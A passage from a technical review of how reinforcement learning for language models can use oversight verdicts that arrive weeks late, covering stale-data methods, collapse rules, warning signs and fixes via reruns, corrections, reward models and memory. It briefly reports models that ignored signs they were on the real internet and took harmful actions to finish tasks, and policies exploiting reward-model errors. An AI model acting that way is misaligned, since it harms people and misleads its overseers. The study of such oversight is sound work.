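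Their method, M2PO, replaces the limit on each token with a limit on the whole batch. It computes the average squared log-ratio,

M₂ = (1/N) Σᵢ (log ρᵢ)²

and drops the most extreme tokens until M₂ is no more than 0.04. Squaring stops a large rise from cancelling a large fall. The limit covers only tokens that have already moved the way the update would push them: good ones that have become more likely and bad ones that have become less likely. All other tokens keep their full importance ratio.

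Suppose a batch has 1,000 tokens to which the limit applies. The log-ratio is 0.1 for 990 of them and 2 for the other ten, so M₂ is 0.050. M2PO drops three of the ten, which lowers M₂ to 0.038. Ordinary clipping would drop all ten, since a log-ratio of 2 means a ratio of 7.4. When training a 32-billion-parameter model on stale data, GRPO clipped 1.22% of tokens and M2PO dropped 0.06%.

The table gives average accuracy on eight sets of mathematics problems. GSPO is the method described earlier, which uses one averaged ratio for the whole answer.

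| Model | GRPO, fresh data | GRPO, 256 updates old | GSPO, 256 updates old | M2PO, 256 updates old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.2% | 22.5% | 22.6% | 25.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.3% | 45.7% | 44.7% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 33.0% | 30.4% | 30.1% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.7% | 40.1% | 43.2% | 51.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.6% | 46.7% | – | 55.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 51.6% | 47.0% | – | 52.6% |

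M2PO beat stale GRPO on all six models, by up to 11.2 points, with the same limit of 0.04 throughout. It also beat fresh GRPO on five of them, but those runs differ in algorithm as well as data age, so the result doesn't show that old data is better than new. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with M2PO at staleness levels from 0 to 256 gives a cleaner comparison. Older data slowed early training slightly, but all the runs converged to nearly the same accuracy. The table reports each run's best checkpoint, chosen on the same eight test sets used for scoring, which somewhat inflates every method's results.

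Zheng and colleagues also tried four other methods on the Llama model at this staleness, and most broke down early. One of the four was AReaL's decoupled objective, which in theory looked well suited to late verdicts.

### OAPL: regression on a fixed target

OAPL, Ritter and colleagues' alternative to importance weights, looks for a policy with a high reward that stays close to the behaviour policy μ. For each prompt, it maximises

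E_π[r] − β KL(π ‖ μ)

where β sets the price of moving away. To find the best policy, define

Z = E_μ[exp(r/β)] and π*(y) = μ(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here y is a complete answer, and dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting these definitions into the objective gives

E_π[r] − β KL(π ‖ μ) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term on the right doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two policies match, so π* is the best policy. Taking the logarithm of its definition gives

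β log( π*(y) / μ(y) ) = r(y) − V*, with V* = β log Z

The right-hand side is an advantage with V* as its baseline. The average in Z is over the old policy's answers, so a group of G old answers is enough to estimate it:

V̂ = β log( (1/G) Σᵢ exp(rᵢ/β) )

OAPL then trains the policy to satisfy the equation by minimising the squared error:

loss = Σᵢ ( β log( π(yᵢ) / μ(yᵢ) ) − (rᵢ − V̂) )²

Suppose two answers out of eight are correct and β is 1. Then V̂ is 0.36, so the target log-ratio is 0.64 for a correct answer and −0.36 for a wrong one. Meeting these targets makes correct answers 1.9 times as likely and wrong ones 0.7 times as likely, which raises the success rate from 25% to about 48%. The gradient shrinks as the policy approaches the targets and reverses if the policy passes them. A policy gradient needs clipping because it has no such stopping point.

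In the mathematics experiments, a 4-billion-parameter model generated answers with weights that the trainer refreshed every 50 updates. OAPL beat a version of GRPO whose data were at most one update old on all three competition sets, and it still learned steadily when the trainer refreshed the weights every 100 updates. Ritter and colleagues repeated each main run three times, which is rare in this literature.

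The longest gap came in an experiment on code. A 14-billion-parameter model wrote eight answers to each programming problem, and the team discarded the problems that the model never solved. The model then trained on its answers to the rest for about 400 updates without generating new ones. The improved model answered 4,000 of the problems again and trained on the new answers for four passes. It matched or slightly beat DeepCoder, which another team had trained from the same starting point with a form of GRPO. It used about 200,000 answers, compared with DeepCoder's 650,000. The comparison slightly favors Ritter and colleagues' model, because about a quarter of DeepCoder's training used shorter answers and they reported the best of four checkpoints.

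The experiments also departed from the derivation by using separate values of β in the two formulas instead of a single one. For mathematics, Ritter and colleagues tried 1 and 5 for V̂ but only 0.01 and 0.001 in the loss. With 0.01 in the loss, the target for a correct answer in the example is a log-ratio of 64, so the penalty for moving away from the old policy is far weaker than the derivation suggests.

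### μ-GRPO: 1,024 updates from one batch

*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* goes further with a method called μ-GRPO. The current policy generates a very large set of answers and is trained on them for 1,024 updates before generating the next set. A run of 4,096 updates therefore needs four rounds of generation, compared with 1,024 when the policy generates new answers every four updates.

The first experiments showed the same trade-off as M2PO. With the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, clipping removed the gradient from more and more tokens, and accuracy levelled off early. With a range of 0 to 5, the model learned quickly and then collapsed.

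The trouble started with low-scoring answers. Under ordinary clipping, training stops pushing down a token in such an answer once its probability has fallen by 20%, but with a lower limit of 0 it never stops. All 1,024 updates use answers from the same frozen policy, so the same kinds of mistake recur and training keeps suppressing them. Some tokens that were fairly likely under the old policy end up less than one ten-thousandth as likely.

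These extremely unlikely tokens do little damage themselves, because their tiny ratios shrink their gradients. The text after them does the damage. It still gets strong updates because a token's own ratio ignores how unlikely the text before it has become. The team confirmed this by leaving out parts of such answers. Leaving out the ordinary tokens after the extremely unlikely ones prevented collapse, but leaving out only the extremely unlikely ones did not.

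μ-GRPO keeps the loose range and adds a veto. If any token in a below-average answer has a ratio under 0.0001, the update skips the whole answer. The trainer repeats the check at every update. On average, the veto removed between 0.2% and 4% of tokens, depending on the model. It was most active in the first round, where it removed 15% of the tokens for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Model | GRPO, new answers every 4 updates | GRPO, every 1,024 | M2PO, every 1,024 | μ-GRPO, every 1,024 |
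|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.6% | 18.3% | 21.4% | 22.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.3% | 41.8% | 46.8% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 29.5% | 25.5% | 28.1% | 29.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.3% | 41.2% | 50.1% | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 66.1% | 60.2% | 67.8% | 68.6% |

μ-GRPO matched or beat standard GRPO on four of the five models and took about a third less time on average. M2PO also held up well in this independent test. On programming problems, μ-GRPO scored 38.6% against 39.3% for GRPO, in 46 hours instead of 99.

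Longer gaps between new sets of answers lowered scores surprisingly little. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 48.0% with a new set every 1,024 updates, 46.1% with one every 2,048, and 45.7% when all 4,096 updates used answers from the original model. All three scores are higher than the 41.8% for ordinary GRPO with four rounds.

Another result matters more when feedback is scarce. The team fixed the total number of judged answers and varied how many went into each update. Small batches gave 1,259 updates and 44.2% accuracy, while batches eight times as large gave 157 updates and 41.9%. The small batches led to higher accuracy even though they made the data staler.

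### Constant and resetting staleness

The headline staleness figures for these methods are not directly comparable. M2PO's original experiments kept staleness at 256 or slightly more for almost the whole run. In μ-GRPO, it climbs from 0 to 1,023 and drops back to 0, averaging about 512. OAPL follows the same sawtooth pattern, peaking at about 400 in the first round of the code experiment.

A reset lets the policy learn from its current behaviour, including any bad habits it picked up from old data. Without resets, a new mistake doesn't show up in the training data until 256 updates after it appears. Training on late verdicts has no resets either. If reviews always take three weeks, every verdict on the software task and others like it is 2,100 updates old. The constant-staleness result is therefore the closest match, and μ-GRPO's figure of 1,024 is not evidence that it tolerates four times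 as much delay as M2PO.

### When uncorrected GRPO collapses

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, studied plain GRPO without any extra correction for stale data. They varied the learning rate, η, and the synchronisation interval, S, which is the number of updates between refreshes of the policy that writes the answers. Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters collapsed after exactly the same numbers of updates:

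| Interval S | η = 10⁻⁶ | η = 5 × 10⁻⁷ | η = 2 × 10⁻⁷ | η = 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | Stable | Stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | Stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Whether a run collapses depends on Sη, the product of the interval S and the learning rate η. Every run with a product of 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ or less was stable, and every run at 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more collapsed. In longer tests at S = 32, runs were stable up to 2.56 × 10⁻⁶. The largest stable learning rate is therefore roughly proportional to 1/S, and doubling the interval roughly halves it.

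The time of collapse follows a different rule. Among the unstable runs it depends only on the learning rate:

t ≈ 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ / η

At S = 32, cutting the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ only postponed collapse from update 32 to update 320. At 8 × 10⁻⁸, training ran for at least 1,400 updates without collapsing, although the formula predicted collapse at update 400.

Song and colleagues explain both rules by how far the policy moves. Between refreshes, the possible error in the gradient grows with the number of updates and the size of each one. If the error pushes the policy further in the direction it is already moving, and does so strongly enough, the movement sustains itself. Because the optimiser rescales its steps, the policy then moves about the same distance per unit of learning rate however long the interval between refreshes, and collapse follows when it has moved too far. The limit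 on the error follows from fairly standard smoothness assumptions. The self-reinforcement is an additional assumption, and in one simplified version of GRPO it holds only for problems the model usually fails.

Suppose engineers trained one of the Llama models with an interval of 2,100 updates, to match the software verdict. The largest stable learning rate would be about 2.56 × 10⁻⁶ / 2,100 = 1.2 × 10⁻⁹, roughly 800 times lower than the common setting of 10⁻⁶. If they chose 10⁻⁸ as a cautious compromise, the rate would still be eight times too high, and training would collapse after about 3,200 updates, or 32 days at 100 updates a day. Anyone who checked after three weeks would see rising rewards and conclude that the lower rate had worked.

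This example stretches the rule to an interval 65 times longer than any Song and colleagues tested, and the constants don't carry over between systems. In both the M2PO and the μ-GRPO experiments, standard GRPO trained the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, with new answers every four updates. Multiplying the rate by the interval gives 4 × 10⁻⁶, which is above the rule's boundary, but those runs lasted about 4,000 updates and served as the healthy baseline. Differences in batch size, data or the way each system computes the ratio could explain this. Song and colleagues found a constant twice as large for Qwen3-8B, and they recommend measuring it again for each model and set-up. In practice, a lower learning rate needs testing over the full intended length of the run.

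### Warning signs

Reward often keeps rising until just before a collapse, so it is a poor alarm. Other quantities tend to change earlier:

| Sign | What it suggests | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The effective sample size falls | A few answers dominate each update | Compute it from whole-answer ratios and compare it with the first fresh batch |
| The average ratio on low-scoring answers drops well below 1 | Training keeps suppressing text that the policy no longer writes | Average the ratios separately for tokens with negative advantages |
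| Successive gradients point the same way | The policy is drifting in one direction | Log the cosine between each gradient and the previous one |
| The share of clipped tokens climbs | Old data no longer teach the policy much | Log the share separately for old and fresh data |
| The clipped share is exactly zero while the KL divergence grows | The code compares the policy with itself | Recompute the ratio from the logged probabilities |
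| The KL divergence or the gradient's size spikes | Collapse has probably begun | Stop, return to an earlier checkpoint and test it on held-out tasks |

Huang and colleagues responded to the first sign by tying the learning rate to the effective sample size. Age is less informative than any of these measurements, because the policy may have moved further from one trajectory than from another of the same age. Li and colleagues measure that drift as the average size of the log-ratio over stored text. When the verdict on decision 12 arrives, one pass through the model would be enough to calculate this average for that decision.

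*GAC* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the direction of the gradients. The cosine between two gradients is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. With fresh data, the cosine stayed near 0. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on data 8 updates old, it jumped around update 180, and the model collapsed around update 220. With data 16 updates old, the cosine began to rise by update 80, and the model collapsed at update 150.

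Their remedy, Gradient Alignment Control, sets two thresholds for the size of the cosine, c. Below the lower one, training proceeds as usual. Above the upper one, the trainer skips the update. In between, it splits the gradient into a part along the previous gradient and a part at right angles to it, and shrinks only the first:

g_new = (c_low / |c|) · g_along + g_across

For instance, if the lower threshold were 0.05 and the cosine were 0.2, the part along the previous gradient would shrink to a quarter of its size. With data 16 updates old, Qwen3-8B averaged 53.7% under this rule, compared with 48.0% for uncorrected GRPO and 53.8% with fresh data. Training also stayed stable with data 32 updates old, the oldest tested.

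A low cosine does not guarantee that a run is safe. When Song and colleagues trained models close to the stability boundary, the cosine settled at the level of a healthy run and rose again only around the time the reward fell. A high cosine can also be harmless, because a batch of late verdicts about the same widespread fault should push several updates in a row in the same direction. Skipping those updates would delay the repair.

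Xu and colleagues' results also conflict with the evidence for M2PO. In their tests, M2PO scored 2 to 5 points below fresh-data training at a staleness of only 16, while two other teams found little or no loss at 256 and 1,024.

### How a comparison can go wrong

Conflicts like this may come from the code around a method. In *Probe the Harness*, Pan (2026) tested SAN, a method that does not use the old policy's probabilities. Pan compared it with PPO's clipping and with truncated importance sampling, which here capped each token's ratio at 2. SAN finished ahead in two training systems, but Pan then checked the scripts and logs line by line and found four faults.

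With a refresh every 96 updates, the PPO version reached only 10% to 28% accuracy, while a variant of SAN reached 75% to 77%. But PPO's clipping never took effect, because the code computed its ratio against the current policy's own probabilities, recomputed at the start of each update. With one update per batch, that ratio is always 1, so nothing was clipped or corrected for staleness. The divergence between the current policy and the one that generated the data reached 7 to 9 nats per token, thousands of times the drift assumed for the software task. Leaving the factor π_prox/μ out of the decoupled objective would likewise leave updates from late verdicts uncorrected for staleness, and the training log would look normal.

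A second fault caused three runs of truncated importance sampling to use the same data order when they were supposed to differ. A third made the smaller system train on its first batch 33 times in a row while old data accumulated. Truncated importance sampling scored zero under that schedule and about 70% when every update used new answers. Zheng and colleagues avoided this by using different data at each step of the start-up period. The last fault was that the code for two variants of SAN did not match their formula.

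After the repairs, truncated importance sampling matched SAN in the larger system, with 76% to 79% at the same refresh interval, but SAN still led by 7 to 10 points in the smaller one. Pan recommends logging the ratio against the policy that generated the data, recording which batch each update used, and testing every loss against its written formula. Pan also advises finding where a baseline breaks down before comparing anything with it. Most of the results in this section come from one run per setting, so a gap of a point or two between methods means little.

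### Converting weeks into updates

Whether a delay of weeks falls within the tested range depends on how fast the trainer makes updates. Few papers report both a training run's duration and its number of updates. Both figures are available for the μ-GRPO experiments, which trained small models on four GPUs, and for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The rows for the small models describe runs that used standard GRPO.

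| Training run | Updates a day | Updates in 21 days | Time to make 256 updates | Time to make 1,024 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The software example | 100 | 2,100 | 2.6 days | 10 days |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, programming | 990 | 21,000 | 6 hours | 25 hours |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 1,260 | 26,000 | 5 hours | 20 hours |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 1,690 | 35,000 | 4 hours | 15 hours |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 4,150 | 87,000 | 1.5 hours | 6 hours |

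At the pace of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the staleness in the M2PO tests corresponds to about five hours. Feedback that arrived after three weeks would be about 100 times as stale. Even the most extreme μ-GRPO run, which made all 4,096 updates from the original model's answers, would span little more than three days at that pace. None of the published runs in the table lasted three weeks, so none could have tested such a delay. In slower training, the same delay would span fewer updates, only 210 to 840 on FutureWorld's daily schedule.

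These conversions are rough because updates vary in how much they change the policy. A run with a tenth of the learning rate usually changes its policy less per update and could probably tolerate older data. Large production runs may tolerate older data than these small runs, or need fresher data. A team can test its own system by saving answers from a tractable task, waiting three weeks, then training on them and measuring the drift and the loss in accuracy.

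### What carries over to late verdicts

The experiments show that old answers can remain informative for hundreds of updates, and that much of the damage from training on them comes from how ordinary GRPO handles them. This should hold beyond mathematics, since the explanation depends on probabilities, not on the subject of the problems. The conditions were otherwise much easier than those in which oversight feedback arrives late.

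Feedback was plentiful and almost free. A μ-GRPO run used about a million scored answers. The ten reviewers in the earlier example, who each judge two trajectories a day, would produce 420 verdicts in three weeks and take about 137 years to reach a million. An automatic check of a final answer is also rarely wrong, whereas reviewers disagree and miss things. Methods that stay stable with 256 exact scores per update could behave quite differently with a handful of uncertain ones.

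The problems and the standard of success also stayed the same. An old answer to a mathematics problem is still right or wrong by the same test, and the current policy still faces similar problems. In three weeks of software work, however, the codebase, the tools and the users' requests may all have changed. The policy in the software task also spent the interval learning from a misleading provisional reward, which none of these models did.

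However, the tests were harsher in one respect, because nearly all their training data were old after the first updates, whereas late verdicts would be a small part of a mostly fresh stream. If each update uses 512 trajectories, the reviewers' 420 verdicts arrive alongside more than a million fresh trajectories. So few verdicts are unlikely to cause collapse unless some of them have very large weights.

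M2PO and μ-GRPO would need some changes before they could handle the verdict on decision 12. Like ordinary GRPO, they don't limit the ratio of a bad action that has become more common, so the verdict would count in full against a choice that the provisional pass had reinforced. But M2PO limits only M₂, the average squared log-ratio across the batch. If late-judged tokens made up 1% of a batch and had an average squared log-ratio of 1, they would add only 0.01 to M₂, and M2PO might drop none of them, however extreme their ratios were. The trainer would have to compute a separate average for old data.

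μ-GRPO's veto has the opposite problem with long trajectories. If one token in 10,000 had fallen below the threshold, about 86% of 20,000-token trajectories would contain at least one. The veto would then discard most verdicts of "faulty" and keep every verdict of "sound", which is a terrible bias for oversight. A milder version skips only the text after the unlikely token, and it scored almost as well in the mathematics tests (47.6% against 48.0%). Under that version, decision 12 would drop out only if such a token came before or within it, which would happen about a fifth of the time.

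OAPL fits this setting worst. If a reviewer judges only one answer to a task, V̂ equals that answer's own reward and the advantage is always zero. The loss would then contain no information about the fault and would only pull the policy back toward its behaviour of three weeks ago. This pull can do harm even with a full group of verdicts. Suppose the current policy is already e²⁰ times less likely than the old one to produce a certain faulty trajectory, as in the earlier estimate of drift. With β = 1, the target in the example with two sound answers out of eight is a log-ratio of −0.36, so OAPL would make the faulty trajectory more likely again. Smaller values of β weaken the pull, but a target anchored to the old policy is useful only while it still makes sense to stay close to that policy.

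## Using a verdict when old actions cannot be reweighted

Importance ratios are of little use once the current policy would almost never repeat the actions in an old trajectory, or once a different model has replaced the old one. But the verdict can still be true, and there are ways to use it without importance ratios.

Some real verdicts come this late. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review and still took until August 2026 to find an incident from January. Anthropic identified two recurring faults in the incidents. Its models tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to take harmful actions to complete a task. Engineers can test any later model for both faults, even if that model is very unlikely to write the original text.

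The reason is that the probability of seeing a piece of work together with its verdict has two factors:

P(work, verdict | task) = π(work | task) × P(verdict | task, work)

Training changes only π, the chance that the model produces this work. A reviewer with a consistent standard would give the same work the same verdict whoever produced it. This is more reliable for a whole piece of work than for a single decision, because the harm from decision 12 also depends on what the policy does afterward.

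Suppose decision 12 in the running example was to save times without a time zone. The tests passed because they all ran in one time zone, and the fault surfaced three weeks later when a customer abroad used the software. The engineers can run the task again, train on a corrected answer, update a reward model, or store the lesson in a memory that the model reads.

### Running the old task again

The engineers restore the files and tools to their state at the start of the task and turn the reviewer's report into a test. They confirm that the test fails on the old work and passes on a repaired version. The current policy then attempts the task several times, and GRPO trains on the results as usual. As with restarts from a saved state, the actions are new and each verdict takes only minutes.

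Eight full attempts at the software task would take 160,000 tokens, plus the work of writing the test. Keeping the first 11 decisions from the log and regenerating only decision 12 takes 1,600 tokens for eight attempts. OpenAI uses a similar method to evaluate models before release. It removes the old model's response from a recent conversation and has the candidate model write a new one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that this method generally outperforms traditional evaluations. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the tests covered four models and about 1.3 million conversations.

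Regenerating one old decision may train the current policy on a situation it would never reach, because the old policy wrote everything before that decision. Old tasks also become less representative. OpenAI had five newer models answer about 100,000 older public conversations, and cautioned that these conversations might not bring out the same failures as current use.

It makes sense to check whether the current policy still has the fault before training to fix it. *Pioneer Agent* (2026) describes a system that retrains small deployed models. The system groups a model's failures, then probes the live model to confirm that each weakness is systematic. If the time-zone fault appeared in none of 20 attempts, there might be nothing to fix, although a fault rate of up to about 14% would still be consistent with that result.

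GRPO also needs the attempts to get different results. If the current policy makes the mistake 99% of the time, all eight attempts get the same result in 92% of groups. *Where RL Breaks* (2026) points out that in reinforcement learning, a policy learns how to act in a situation only from the continuations it samples there. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) offers a partial remedy. When every new answer fails, the trainer replaces one with a correct answer from an earlier step, if it has one.

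Repeating the same few tasks cannot make up for a shortage of verdicts. *Prompt replay* (2026) reused old prompts with fresh answers, favouring prompts that the model passed about half the time. The model learned faster at first, but with heavy reuse its progress could level off earlier, and it eventually did no better than a model trained the ordinary way.

Rebuilding the old environment may be the hardest part. *AgentBug-Smith* (2026) tried to reproduce old bugs in AI agent systems automatically, using three models. Of 521 failed attempts, 432 failed because of the environment alone, for example because logs were missing or software would not install. *From Software History to Executable Regression Tasks* (2026) turns a recorded set-up process into a recipe that runs in a fresh container, an isolated software environment. The method forbids changing the program's own code, even to get it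 running, because a change could introduce the fix under investigation. Saving a container image on the day of the task would avoid much of this work.

Rerunning the task also requires a test that detects the fault. The policy might learn to pass that one test without learning about time zones, so the engineers should have other checks for the same fault that are not used in training.

### Training on a corrected answer

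If the current policy nearly always makes the mistake, or nobody can rebuild the environment, an expert can write the response the model should have given. The trainer loads the stored context of decision 12 and minimises

loss = −Σⱼ log π(yⱼ | context, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁)

where y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the corrected response. The loss contains no old probabilities. It also works for a replacement model, since the trainer can split the corrected text into the new model's tokens. The cost is the expert's time and one training example of about 200 tokens. The main assumptions are that the reviewer named the right step and that the correction is right.

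*CausalOPD* (2026) keeps the steps before the first detected error as fixed context and trains only on the repaired step and those that follow. This rule suits old trajectories because training on the first 11 decisions would pull the policy back toward its behaviour of three weeks ago.

A reviewer's explanation may be worth more than the correction itself. Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Corrected Actions*, had four student models attempt shopping tasks on WebShop and customer-service tasks for an airline and a retailer. An expert model judged every turn and, for each wrong one, wrote a critique and a corrected action. In their method, CAFT, the mistake stays in the context, followed by a message that it was wrong, and the student learns to write the critique and then the correction. After training, the student works alone and nobody prompts it to criticise itself. Averaged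 over the eight combinations of model and task set, success on held-out tasks was as follows:

| What the student learned from its mistakes | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained) | 42.8% |
| The corrected action, with the mistake removed from the context | 51.2% |
| The corrected action, with the mistake left in | 52.5% |
| The critique alone | 57.4% |
| The critique and the corrected action | 59.5% |

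CAFT beat training on corrected actions with the mistake removed in all eight combinations. The average gain of 8.4 points somewhat overstates the typical gain, because about 40% of it comes from a 27-point gain for one small model on WebShop. Critiques alone also beat corrections alone every time, which is encouraging for oversight because a reviewer can often explain a fault more easily than fix it.

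The expert model also had the reference answers and grading criteria. When it lacked them, success fell by an average of 7.5 points for the three smaller students. A reviewer who reports three weeks later has a similar advantage because they know how the work turned out.

Zeng and colleagues trained each model on its own recent mistakes, but decision 12 is 2,100 updates old. The current policy may reach decision 12 with different files open and a different plan, so a correction written for the old situation might not help. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, address this by having the student start a software task and an expert take over at a random turn within the first 30. They train only on the expert's part of the trajectories that pass all the tests.

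On a standard set of software bugs, this improved on ordinary imitation of the expert by 14% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 13% for a 32-billion-parameter model, in relative terms. The size of the gain is a little uncertain because results also depend on how a model is evaluated. One rival 32-billion-parameter model fixed 36.4% of the bugs in Lauffer and colleagues' evaluation but 40.2% in its developers' own, a relative difference of about 10%.

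For the software task, the current policy would make the first 11 decisions again, and the expert would take over at the twelfth. The correction would then apply to a situation the current policy reaches, but this also requires a working copy of the old environment.

### Updating the reward model

A reward model learns to predict verdicts from the task and the work. When the late verdict arrives, engineers add the work and its verdict to the reward model's training data or the examples in its prompt. The updated model then scores fresh work from the current policy, and its score replaces the provisional reward. This method assumes that the fault leaves a visible sign in the work and that the reward model can recognise that sign in work it has not seen. It also needs many more verdicts than a rerun or a corrected answer does.

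Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied what happens when the policy moves away from the work the reward model learned from. Their reward model learns from pairs of answers, a and b, for which a reviewer has chosen the better one. To make it accurate on the current policy's answers, they multiply each pair's loss by

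w = π_now(a) π_now(b) / ( π_old(a) π_old(b) )

The reviewer's preference does not appear in w because it does not depend on which policy wrote the answers. The team trains the policy against one reward model for 100,000 samples, then retrains the reward model on the same labels with new weights.

In the main experiments, a large reward model stood in for human reviewers. A 1-billion-parameter model trained to summarise text with standard PPO beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time. The figure was 71.4% with one reweighted retraining and 73.6% with two, averaged over three runs. The method also beat PPO for larger models and on a chatbot task.

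Reweighting the labels probably explains only a small part of this. These weights have the same variance problem as other importance weights, so Ackermann and colleagues raise them to the power of 0.001. A pair of answers that has become e¹⁰⁰ times less likely then keeps about 90% of its weight, so the reward model is trained on almost the same data as before. Their method also changes the KL penalty, which limits how far the policy moves from a reference model. It replaces the original reference with the latest policy. In a single-run comparison, PPO scored 59.6% and PPO with only the new reference scored 67.5%. The full method scored 68.6% with one retraining and 71.7% with two.

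For the software task, weights this flat would have almost the same effect as adding the verdict unweighted, which may be good enough. Reweighting matters when a reward model is too simple to be accurate everywhere, so that improving its accuracy in some regions reduces it in others. A more flexible model can learn from old labels directly, as long as the old work is similar enough to the new work.

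#### When the reward model falls behind

In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) show how badly a fixed reward model can fail. They trained a model to propose changes to how other language models are built and trained. A true verdict on a proposal requires a training run, which takes about 45 GPU-hours for a 486-million-parameter model. As a reward model, they used GPT-6 Sol with 100 records of real experiments in its prompt.

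At step 16, the fixed reward model ranked pairs of proposals correctly 72% of the time. By step 128 this had fallen to 37%, which is worse than guessing. In the main version, the team paused training four times, actually ran some of the current policy's highest-rated proposals, and added an average of 34 results to the prompt each time. Accuracy was still 61% at step 128.

One error shows how the decline happened. The fixed reward model overrated a change to the optimiser for one family of models, predicting a gain of 0.7 to 1.25 when the true result was a loss of 1.46. By step 64, this kind of change had grown from 30% to 79% of the policy's training proposals for that family. In the main version, the first update added the true result, and the share fell to 8%.

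Testing the highest-rated proposals led to an average real gain of 17.06 thousandths of a bit per byte, compared with 10.84 for a random selection of current proposals. Using the same number of runs to collect extra records before training gave 14.76. Reviewers may therefore benefit from examining the work the reward model rates highest, in addition to the random audits that estimate the overall fault rate.

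The fixed reward model fell below chance within 128 updates, which is discouraging for late oversight because a verdict that arrives after 21 days describes work from 2,100 updates earlier. Updating the reward model regularly would help, but each update would rely on verdicts about a much older policy.

Decline is not inevitable, though. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tested a judge that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. Over 100 training steps and 25,600 answers from a 1.7-billion-parameter policy, the judge's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy. However, the answers could be checked against an answer key, and 100 steps is a short run. *EvoRS* (2026) concludes from earlier research that engineers have to measure a reward model's reliability on the current policy's own responses, because accuracy on a fixed test set does not guarantee reliability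 on those responses.

#### How many verdicts a reward model needs

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, measured how well models can be trained with a small number of expert judgements. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan alignment research. Stronger Claude models stood in for the expert, and weaker reward models provided the rewards. They updated these reward models with new expert feedback on the current policy's work, then continued training.

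Direct training on expert scores took on the order of 100,000 judgements. Fine-tuning the reward model on the expert's written judgements recovered about 80% of the improvement for stories, using up to 20 times fewer judgements. For research plans, it recovered all of the improvement with 10 times fewer. Adding guidance from the expert's feedback to the reward model's prompt recovered at most 35%. For research plans, adding this guidance worked no better than training against the weak reward model with its original prompt.

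Written feedback was essential for lasting improvement. When the reward model learned only from scores, the policy began to exploit the reward model's errors within 200 steps of every update. Training on the written feedback without the scores worked as well as training on both. A report that explains the time-zone fault is therefore much more useful than a verdict of "faulty" alone.

The smallest fine-tuning experiments began with 3,000 judgements. The ten reviewers in the earlier example would need 150 days to produce that many, but only five days to produce the 100 records that Lin and colleagues started with. A small review team would probably have to put verdicts in the prompt and accept a weaker reward model.

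Ye and Benton also found it hard to reverse the damage once a policy had exploited the reward model. In their prompt-based experiments they asked the expert for about 100 judgements every 50 steps, and stopped when the expert's score fell. With a 21-day delay, the warning would come 2,100 updates too late. The engineers would need to keep old checkpoints and be willing to go back to one.

### Keeping the lesson in a memory

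The fastest option is to record the lesson in a memory that the model searches before it acts, leaving its weights unchanged. Once the verdict arrives, the model or a reviewer writes a short rule, such as "when saving a time, save its time zone too", and files it under a question that a future task might raise. The model uses a few dozen tokens each time it reads a rule. The rule helps only if the model recognises the situation, finds the rule and follows it.

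*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested this on 97 simulated customer-service tasks for a bank, with four attempts at each. All versions of the agent could search about 700 policy documents. After each attempt, one version learned only whether it had succeeded. Another also received the correct sequence of actions when it failed. Both then wrote a rule into memory.

| Feedback | Mistral Large | Claude Sonnet 5 |
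|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4% | 24.8% |
| Verdict only | 10.3% | Not tested |
| Verdict, plus a correction after failures | 17.0% | 39.7% |
| None, but able to read the other model's memory | 28.9% | 31.4% |

Corrections helped Mistral Large solve 22 of the 84 tasks it had never solved without memory, whereas verdicts alone helped it solve only five. The last row shows that each model benefited from rules the other had written, which is promising for cases where a new model has replaced the old one.

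These gains come from repeating the same tasks. When the agent first tried a late task, the memory already held lessons from most of the others, but those lessons made little difference. On first attempts, Mistral Large solved nine of the 97 tasks with corrections, five with verdicts only and six with no memory. Tablan and colleagues suggest that lessons from other tasks helped little because each task depends on its own rule. The time-zone lesson is more general, but the experiment gives no evidence that such a lesson would carry over to a different program.

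The feedback in that study was always correct. *Feedback Adaptation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Bang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested stored corrections that contained errors. On one set of factual questions, a model scored 36.2% before expert feedback and 49.2% with correct answers in its memory. The score fell to 44.1% when half of the stored answers were wrong and to 37.2% when three quarters were. A few bad verdicts would do limited damage on average, but a wrong rule could still mislead the model whenever the rule applied.

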